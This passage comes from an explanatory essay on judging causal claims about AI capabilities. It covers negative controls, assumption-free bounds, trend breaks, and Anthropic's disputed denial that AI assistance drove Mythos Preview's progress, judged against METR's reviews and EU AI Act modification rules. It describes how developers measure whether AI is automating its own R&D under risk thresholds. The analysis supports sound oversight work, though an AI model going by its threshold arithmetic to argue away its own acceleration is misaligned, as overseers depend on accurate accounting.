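A developer could use the memorisation design to test whether its model had memorised the code reviews. Skill at finding vulnerabilities is harder to study this way, because the reviews may affect the model's performance on every vulnerability task, leaving no unaffected tasks for comparison.

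### Checking for hidden differences

Negative controls can reveal that two groups differed in a way the analyst hadn't measured. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues examined the finding that older people who had a flu vaccine were much less likely to die in winter. They found that vaccinated people also died less often before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them, so the vaccinated group must have been healthier from the start.

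For the two lines of models, history questions could serve the same purpose as the months before flu season, since code reviews shouldn't affect a model's knowledge of history. Suppose the fine-tuned line's score on history rose by 4 points less than the sister's. Something other than the code reviews reduced its gain, such as a tighter limit on answer length. If this also reduced its gain on the vulnerability tasks by 4 points, the effect of the fine-tuning there was 2 + 4 = 6 points, which is above the 5-point margin.

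A negative control that shows no difference is reassuring only if the hidden problem would have affected it. For example, a fault in the software that runs code could lower the vulnerability score without changing the history score. A better control for that fault would use the same software but need no skill at finding flaws, such as running a program and reporting its output. The control also needs enough questions, because with too few, noise can hide a 4-point bias.

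The developer can check the comparison method with a negative control, an intervention not expected to affect the capability. If fine-tuning a third model line on radiological images also appears to raise its vulnerability score by several points, the method is probably producing effects that don't exist.

### What the scores show without any assumptions

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski worked out what an analyst can conclude from data without assuming anything about unobserved outcomes. His bounds are simplest for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a model can break into a certain test system.

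Suppose developers fine-tuned 40% of a group of models, and half of those succeed. Of the other 60%, only 30% succeed.

1. If developers had fine-tuned every model, the share succeeding would include the 20% of all models that are fine-tuned and do succeed. The 60% without fine-tuning might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the total lies between 20% and 80%.
2. If developers had fine-tuned none, the share would include the 18% that succeed without it. The 40% with fine-tuning could have gone either way, so the total lies between 18% and 58%.
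3. The average effect is therefore between 20 − 58 = −38 points and 80 − 18 = +62 points.

These bounds are 100 points apart, and other data would give the same width. Write p for the share of models that are fine-tuned, a for the success rate among them and b for the success rate among the rest. The bounds are

lower bound = pa − [(1 − p)b + p]

upper bound = [pa + (1 − p)] − (1 − p)b

The upper bound minus the lower bound is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever p, a and b are. The bounds also always include zero, because the lower bound can be rewritten as −[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b], which can't be positive, and the upper bound as pa + (1 − p)(1 − b), which can't be negative. So without assumptions, no amount of data from existing models can show that fine-tuning has an effect or rule one out.

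Different assumptions support different claims. If we assume that fine-tuning never makes a model fail where it would otherwise have succeeded, the lower bound rises to zero. The upper bound stays at 62 points, so this assumption doesn't help a developer that wants to deny an effect.

The developer has to assume something about how the models differed to begin with. Suppose the models that developers chose to fine-tune would have succeeded at least as often as the others under the same treatment. The effect is then at most the observed gap of 50 − 30 = 20 points. But this upper limit might not hold if developers gave extra refusal training to the models they fine-tuned on risky material, because those models might have succeeded less often than the others under the same treatment.

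### How much a hidden factor could conceal

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In its best-known early use, in 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues defended the claim that smoking causes lung cancer against the suggestion that some hidden trait made people both smoke and get the disease. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

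A developer that denies an effect has to ask how strong a hidden factor would need to be to conceal an effect as large as the margin. With an estimate of 2 points and a margin of 5, the factor would have to lower the fine-tuned models' average by 3 points relative to the others. The reduction equals the factor's effect on a model's score multiplied by how much more common it is among the fine-tuned models:

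| The factor lowers a model's score by | It must be more common among fine-tuned models by |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 percentage points |
| 6 points | 50 percentage points |
| 10 points | 30 percentage points |
| 30 points | 10 percentage points |

A factor that lowers scores by less than 3 points can't conceal the effect, even if every fine-tuned model has it and no other model does. But when the developer has only two lines of models, a hidden factor can easily be present in only one. Any unnoticed difference that lowers the fine-tuned line's scores by 3 points would then conceal the effect.

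This calculation does not account for chance, so the developer should start from the upper confidence bound instead of the estimate. If the upper bound is 4.5 points, it is only half a point below the margin. A factor that lowers scores by 10 points would close that gap if it were only 5 percentage points more common among the fine-tuned models.

The developer can judge how strong a hidden factor would have to be by comparing it with a known one. In the example with 100 models, leaving out the base model moved the estimate from 1 point to 7.6, a shift of 6.6. To conceal a 5-point effect behind the adjusted estimate of 1, a hidden factor would have to lower the estimate by 4 points, about 60% of the base model's influence. Extra refusal training could plausibly have that much influence. The developer still has to investigate whether such a factor exists.

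### Changes in the speed of progress

Outsiders who can't find a comparable model without the intervention often look for a change in a trend instead. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes it.
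- A mathematics index combines several tests.
- An index based on WeirdML V2 measures how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to the data up to a cutoff date, checked how well they predicted the following months, and repeated this with more data each time.

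Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit these best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed a sudden jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of the other models.

The evidence for an acceleration is much better than the evidence for any one cause. Within the same few months, developers began using far more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning. Because these changes coincided, the trend can't show that any one of them was unimportant.

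On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training did not focus on WeirdML's conditions, which allow a model five attempts and no outside tools. This fits the idea that the acceleration elsewhere came from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers automatically. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

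Splitting a trend by developer helps narrow down its causes. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. This is an informal difference-in-differences. A cause that reached every developer at once, such as better chips on the market, would probably have sped up both companies' progress. The comparison suggests that the cause was something OpenAI did earlier than Anthropic, though each company has few models and their scores are noisy.

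### OpenAI's pre-training record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) records how well OpenAI's base models predict text, measured by log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04.

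In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own software. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

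The figure of seven is less certain than the change itself, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If the earlier decline had been 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

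*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some doubts about the measurement. The set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o in 2024, and the record may not correct for this. That change came too early to cause a break in February 2026. But longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later speed-up look larger than it was.

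If the break is real, something changed in OpenAI's pre-training, but several changes could explain it. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power would then have taken effect almost at once, so many of the causes would have come long before the break. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help show how much of the fall in loss came from bigger training runs.

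The timing of the break therefore rules out only steps that OpenAI first took after February 2026, not a step from 2024 with a delayed effect.

An unbroken trend is even weaker evidence that an intervention had no effect. Suppose a benchmark score has been rising by 10 points a year, but a shortage of good training data would have slowed the rise to 6. If a new method adds 4 points a year, the score keeps rising by 10, and an analyst who looks only for a change in the trend will wrongly conclude that the method did nothing.

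The loss record is more useful for ruling out a cause when an analyst compares it with other measures. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which include the acceleration of 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures the model before reinforcement learning begins. So base models that predict text better are unlikely to have driven OpenAI's acceleration. Pre-training may still have contributed indirectly. For instance, if OpenAI learned to reach the same loss with less computation, it could have used the computation it saved for reinforcement learning.

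In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll reports no break in the ECI or METR's own capability index to match the one in the loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. The scores may also be too imprecise to show a recent break. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, an ECI of 155.1 (range 153.0 to 157.2), and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, 156.2 (range 153.7 to 159.7). With ranges this wide, capability growth could have sped up in February without visibly bending the index for some time.

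## Anthropic's claim that AI assistance did not cause its faster progress

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of earlier Claude models than the company's past trend predicted, and denied that AI help with research was the reason. The intervention here is researchers' use of the company's current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and the outcome is how fast the company's models improve. Nobody can rerun a year of Anthropic's research without AI, so both the company and its critics have to argue from trends, dates and staff testimony.

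The question matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force in April, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its automation of AI research dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling the pace. The worry is a feedback loop in which better models build still better ones. New staff or more chips can also speed up progress, so Anthropic wanted to count only the acceleration that AI caused.

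### The index and the slope ratio

Anthropic measures its progress with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple form, the expected score of a model with ability A on a benchmark with difficulty D is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

where k describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, so nobody outside can recalculate it.

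The slope ratio compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one:

1. Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its models and keeps only the models that raised the company's top score.
2. It picks one of these models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. It divides the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic did this three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

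The range is so wide because the ratio depends on which model the line starts from. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, each 3 points better than the last, and then one that is 9 points better. A line from the previous model to the new one rises three times as fast as the old trend. A line that starts one model earlier rises 12 points over two releases, which is twice as fast, and one that starts two models earlier rises 15 points over three, or 1.7 times as fast. A single model above the trend also can't show whether progress has sped up or only jumped once, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would last.

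Anthropic checked the ratio by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It was least sure about the choice of benchmarks. Most are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few can help determine the model's position on the index, and a different reasonable selection could have moved it up or down.

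### Two denials of different strength

Anthropic made two claims about what caused the gains. The stronger was that they were "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D", which, read literally, means that AI-accelerated R&D contributed nothing. The weaker was that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of progress into one. This only limits the size of AI's effect, and would be true even if AI raised the pace by 80%. Much of Anthropic's evidence supports only the weaker claim.

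Anthropic tested its models on a set of research tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code. A model that failed them probably lacked the skills needed to accelerate research. Mythos Preview passed the level set for eight hours of expert work on every task, so the tests could no longer provide evidence that the model lacked these skills. Anthropic then relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees, watched the model at work, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers.

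A survey of 18 people gave similar evidence. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. But asking only the people who said yes to reconsider can lower the count and cannot raise it. A model may also save every researcher a lot of time without being able to replace any of them.

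### Anthropic's four reasons

The most direct evidence on what caused the gains came from interviews in which Anthropic's own staff credited the advances to people. Interviews can identify a large contribution that somebody remembers, but they are much worse at finding many small ones, such as an afternoon saved on each of several hundred experiments. The question is also counterfactual, because researchers have to judge when the same advance would have come without AI. Anthropic could have included a positive control by asking the same questions about a project where its records showed how much the AI had contributed. If staff understated the AI's contribution to that project, their denials elsewhere would be weak evidence.

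The second reason was timing. The index began rising faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's staff could not use even an early version until 24 February 2026. The model therefore can't have contributed to the research behind it, except perhaps in the last six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. This argument is sound for Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out AI assistance in general, because researchers already had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Mythos Preview also learned partly from synthetic data that other models had written. Whether this counts as AI doing research depends on the definition, but it is a way for earlier models to affect the new one's abilities, and interviews about research ideas could easily miss it.

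Anthropic also argued that productivity is only weakly linked to progress. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to work out what that would do to the overall pace:

1. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If both matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of productivity, so four times the productivity doubles it.
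2. Models also improve because developers train them with more computation, which researchers' productivity does not change. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
3. This implies that software normally supplies between a half and two-thirds of all progress. Doubling it would then raise the overall pace to between 1.5 and 1.7 times the old one.

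The argument narrowly supports the weaker claim. It does not support the stronger one, because 1.5 times the old pace is a large effect. It also covers only what Mythos Preview would do once people were using it, not what had produced the model.

The survey figure may be too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the figure would mean the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. A lower figure would make a doubling of the pace even less likely, but it would also show that we can learn little from asking people how much faster they have become.

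An experiment would be better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot used a single task with a clear measure of success, and both groups had an AI, so it measured the difference between two models, not the effect of AI help as a whole.

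The last reason was that when Anthropic looked into early claims of major contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Checking such claims is good practice, but it can only lower the estimate of the model's contribution, because it misses contributions that nobody claimed. Like the productivity argument, this one concerns the first weeks of the model's use, which came after the index had bent.

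### Why a steady pace would not have cleared AI

Anthropic also stated a general rule that if a company detects no overall acceleration, it can be "reasonably sure" that AI is not causing any. This would make the index an easy way to rule out the feedback loop. The rule fails if something else is slowing the company down, because AI may offset that slowdown and keep the index on its old trend.

Such a cancellation, which the faithfulness assumption rules out, is plausible here because Anthropic itself expects diminishing returns to research effort. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the same pace.

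The rule did no harm in April, because the company had detected an acceleration and went on to look for its cause. In a year when the index stayed on trend, Anthropic would need to check that its staff and computing power had grown as usual, and estimate how much harder new ideas had become to find, before relying on the rule. The same problem affects the slope ratio. If other factors were slowing progress in early 2026, AI could have contributed more than the whole measured rise.

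### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in a May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). The risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but METR did not think the evidence supported this. The risk report relied on a staff survey with few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that METR wanted changed. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

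METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. But the card for Mythos Preview had used another small survey of the same kind, for a stronger model and with less room for error. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that much of the February case was not public, including the research tests, the survey and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

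By August, Anthropic's position had changed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

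An estimate of 1.97 can fairly be described as "below two" or "about two", but only "below two" implies that the model hasn't reached the threshold. If the uncertainty extends to both sides of a limit, a central estimate just under it can't show that the effect is smaller than the limit. METR drew the same distinction in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

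### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On 5 November 2026, METR published the result of a longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures:

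| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How fast has the AECI risen since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does this depend on the analysis? | Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times as fast |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps about 80% |

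The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within a single analysis of the data. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that the choice of analysis matters about as much, and METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. To explain the lower result with other developers' models, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

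The estimate also depends on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one step up at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress. Adding the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. It could also exaggerate the speed-up, because a company tests an internal model before releasing it. If the early part of the trend contains only release dates and the late part also contains internal models, the late part will look steeper than it is.

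According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They had data on how much compute the company used for training, so this claim is much easier to establish than one about AI help. An input that has kept growing at its usual rate is unlikely to have caused a sudden change.

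METR called the 80% figure a guess with substantial uncertainty, and outsiders cannot see the reasoning behind it. If that figure and the estimate of 1.9 are both right, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old pace, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, well short of doubling it. With the same 80% share, AI would have doubled the pace only if the overall figure were about 2.7, near the top of the 95% interval.

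Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on how the threshold is worded. In April, Anthropic counted only the acceleration that AI caused. Under the July version of the policy, as Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if overall progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly due to automation and not to more computing power or other inputs. Roughly doubled overall progress is then enough if AI is plausibly the main cause, and Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

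### Whether the later findings refute the April claim

METR's 80% does not show that Anthropic's denial was wrong, because the two statements are about different periods. Anthropic was explaining gains that came from research in late 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. METR's 80% is for the acceleration under way in October 2026, after staff had worked with Mythos-class models for months. The evidence on the earlier period, if anything, favours Anthropic. METR said that factors other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, and Lorica reports that these factors probably played a larger part then.

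One reading of the index fits both claims. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single large jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matches the data quite well. A one-time event could have caused the jump, and using the new model in research could have caused the faster progress afterwards. But dprkay expected this pattern before looking, and the graph has so few models that other lines fit about as well.

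nostalgebraist offers another cause for the late-2025 break: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived at Anthropic about a year after it had arrived at OpenAI. OpenAI's break in 2024 was also roughly a doubling, and nobody credits it to AI agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Something other than AI help is therefore capable of producing a change of this size. The similarity doesn't prove that the same thing happened at Anthropic, but it makes the April denial more believable than the company's own interviews do. It is also a challenge to METR, since a delayed effect of reinforcement learning might account for part of what METR attributes to AI.

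The evidence to date makes it fairly likely that AI help was not the main cause of Mythos Preview's lead (the minor-cause claim). Nothing published comes close to showing that AI contributed nothing. METR's central figures for October 2026 are still consistent with the weaker claim that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but they are too uncertain to establish it.

### Research compute as a mediator or a separate cause

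METR ruled out the computation that Anthropic uses to train its models. The company also needs computation to try out ideas, which is usually called research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this explains much of the rise, and that AI's share falls below half once it is counted. The argument uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

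software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. Labour is then effectively doubled, and with the same compute, software progress would be 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. But researchers who have twice as many ideas ready to test are worth giving more compute, so a sensible company doubles that too, which multiplies the pace by another 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37. Together they double it:

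1.46 × 1.37 ≈ 2

Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, 55% to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the whole acceleration and compute 36%, and leaves 20% unexplained.

These shares depend on the order in which the two inputs are counted, because their effects multiply. Removing AI while keeping the extra compute would lower the pace from 2 to 1.37, a loss of 63% of the gain. Adding AI without the extra compute would raise the pace from 1 to 1.46, or 46% of the gain. The 55% figure lies between these two results.

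The larger problem is how to count any compute that Anthropic bought because of AI. In a causal graph, one path runs from AI help through labour to progress. If AI help also led the company to buy more research compute, a second path runs through compute. Compute is then a mediator, and the total effect of AI help includes its effect through compute. If the company would have bought the compute anyway, there is no arrow from AI help to compute, and compute is a separate cause.

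The numbers in the example are the same in both cases. The answer depends on what would have happened to research compute without AI help:

| Research compute without AI help | Pace without AI help | AI's share of the doubling | AI's share of the whole acceleration, if METR's 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have kept to its old trend | 1.00 | 100% | 80% |
| Would have risen 41% above it | 1.17 | 78% | 62% |
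| Would have doubled anyway | 1.37 | 55% | 44% |

Tadepalli's argument supports the top row. It assumes that AI gave Anthropic the incentive to scale up research compute, which makes compute a mediator. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can then both be right, because the 80% would measure the total effect of AI and the 44% would measure only the part that did not pass through compute.

There are also reasons to expect a result nearer the bottom row. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and that more revenue means more money for compute. Customer revenue is separate from AI help with Anthropic's research, so the compute it buys would have been available without that help. Even so, the company had to choose whether to use that compute for experiments, training or serving customers, and more productive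 researchers would have made experiments the better choice.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research compute grew. Tadepalli infers the growth from the company's incentives and from interviews in METR's report, where one researcher said that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Extra compute may get more expensive as a company buys more of it, so the company would buy less. Tadepalli estimates that AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. In the example, research compute would then rise by about 23% instead of 100%. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for a company that constantly reviews its use of compute.

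It is also unclear whether the split should apply to METR's figure. If METR already counted research compute among the other causes, its 80% would refer only to labour, and applying the split would subtract compute twice. METR could settle this by explaining how it defined the share, but its reasons are redacted.

Which effect to use depends on the decision. Anthropic's threshold is meant to give early warning of a feedback loop, and compute that the company buys because AI made its researchers more productive is part of that loop. The total effect is therefore the right one for the threshold, though the policy separates "compute" from AI and doesn't cover cases where one leads to the other. A government that considered limiting research compute would need the effect without the extra compute, because the limit would stop AI from acting through it. In the example, AI's effect would shrink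 from a factor of 2 to 1.46. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for such limits, and the argument holds whether compute is a mediator or a separate cause.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

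Redaction affects the parts of the dispute unequally:

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025 | Check it against public benchmark scores, where nostalgebraist finds the same break |
| The pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one | Redraw the published graph, but not recalculate the index or test the internal models |
| Training compute does not explain it | Rely on METR, which saw the data |
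| AI caused about 80% of it | Rely on METR, without its reasons |
| People, not AI, made the advances behind Mythos Preview | Rely on Anthropic |

The claims about causes are the hardest to check. This is partly unavoidable, because the best evidence about why a company's models improved is a description of its discoveries, which competitors would like to have. Still, without METR's access, the public would not know that Anthropic's private estimate in August was so close to two. METR also published a conclusion that was inconvenient for a company about to go public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepts free use of their models.

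The 80% is one group's judgement, and a second group with the same access could reach a different one. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have. Regular figures on compute would show whether research compute rose when AI help did, which Tadepalli had to infer, but not whether it rose because of AI. To determine that, an evaluator would need the company's earlier budgets and forecasts, to see how much research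 compute it had planned to buy before its researchers had the new models.

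## What company frameworks and laws require of a modified model

A safety assessment describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. If the developer or a customer later fine-tunes the model or gives it a new scaffold, someone has to decide whether the assessment still holds. European law, Californian law and the companies' own frameworks handle this differently, and few require anyone to show what the change caused.

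### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it. The duties are heavier for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, someone who fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test is causal, and the law firm CMS calls it the core test in *General-purpose AI models*. As a proxy, the Commission assumes a significant change when the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that can't find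 out or estimate the original figure instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

CMS describes the threshold as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it sound firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that fine-tunes with less computation will probably assume it has no provider's duties. One that exceeds the threshold takes on duties for its modification only, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025).

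The threshold applies only to parties other than the original provider. Orrick notes that anything the original provider does to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The threshold would therefore not apply to the developer in the running example, however long it fine-tuned on code reviews.

### Small changes with large effects

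By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens then takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about one eight-thousandth of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk, yet a billion tokens is a lot of text about exploits or pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues improved their filtered models by training them on biology papers that amounted to 0.05% of the original training, compared with a threshold of 33%. A scaffold needs no training, yet the best one that Qian and colleagues tested nearly doubled a model's accuracy.

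The threshold is also too inclusive, since a company that used a third of the original computation only to improve a model's poetry would become a provider.

Its advantage is that a modifier can work out where it stands from its own records, without testing for dangerous abilities. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The original provider also has to do some of the work, because under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), its risk assessment should cover, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software that others will build around the model and the computation they will use to run it. This covers ordinary scaffolds but not a data set that nobody had thought of.

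Compute is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, but staying under the threshold is very weak evidence that a modification had no effect. Modifiers could often get better evidence easily. They normally have access to the original model, which is the right baseline for measuring the modification's effect, so they could run both models on the same tasks without retraining anything. The Commission could require this comparison from anyone who fine-tunes on material about pathogens or software flaws, however much compute they use.

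The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have also asked the Commission to explore thresholds that take account of capability. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they worried about the Act's separate limit of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes systemic risk. They expected this limit to cover hundreds of models within a few years, but they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies.

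### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories assess a model fully before they put it on the market, and again if the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold. In between, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, or how much computation the model uses to answer.

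If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed, the Code requires less of the signatory. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the signatory doesn't need independent external evaluators for such a model, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that it doesn't need to publish a summary of its model report. OpenAI also treats this status as a reason to skip the update it otherwise considers every six months.

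To claim this status for a particular risk, a signatory needs three things:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

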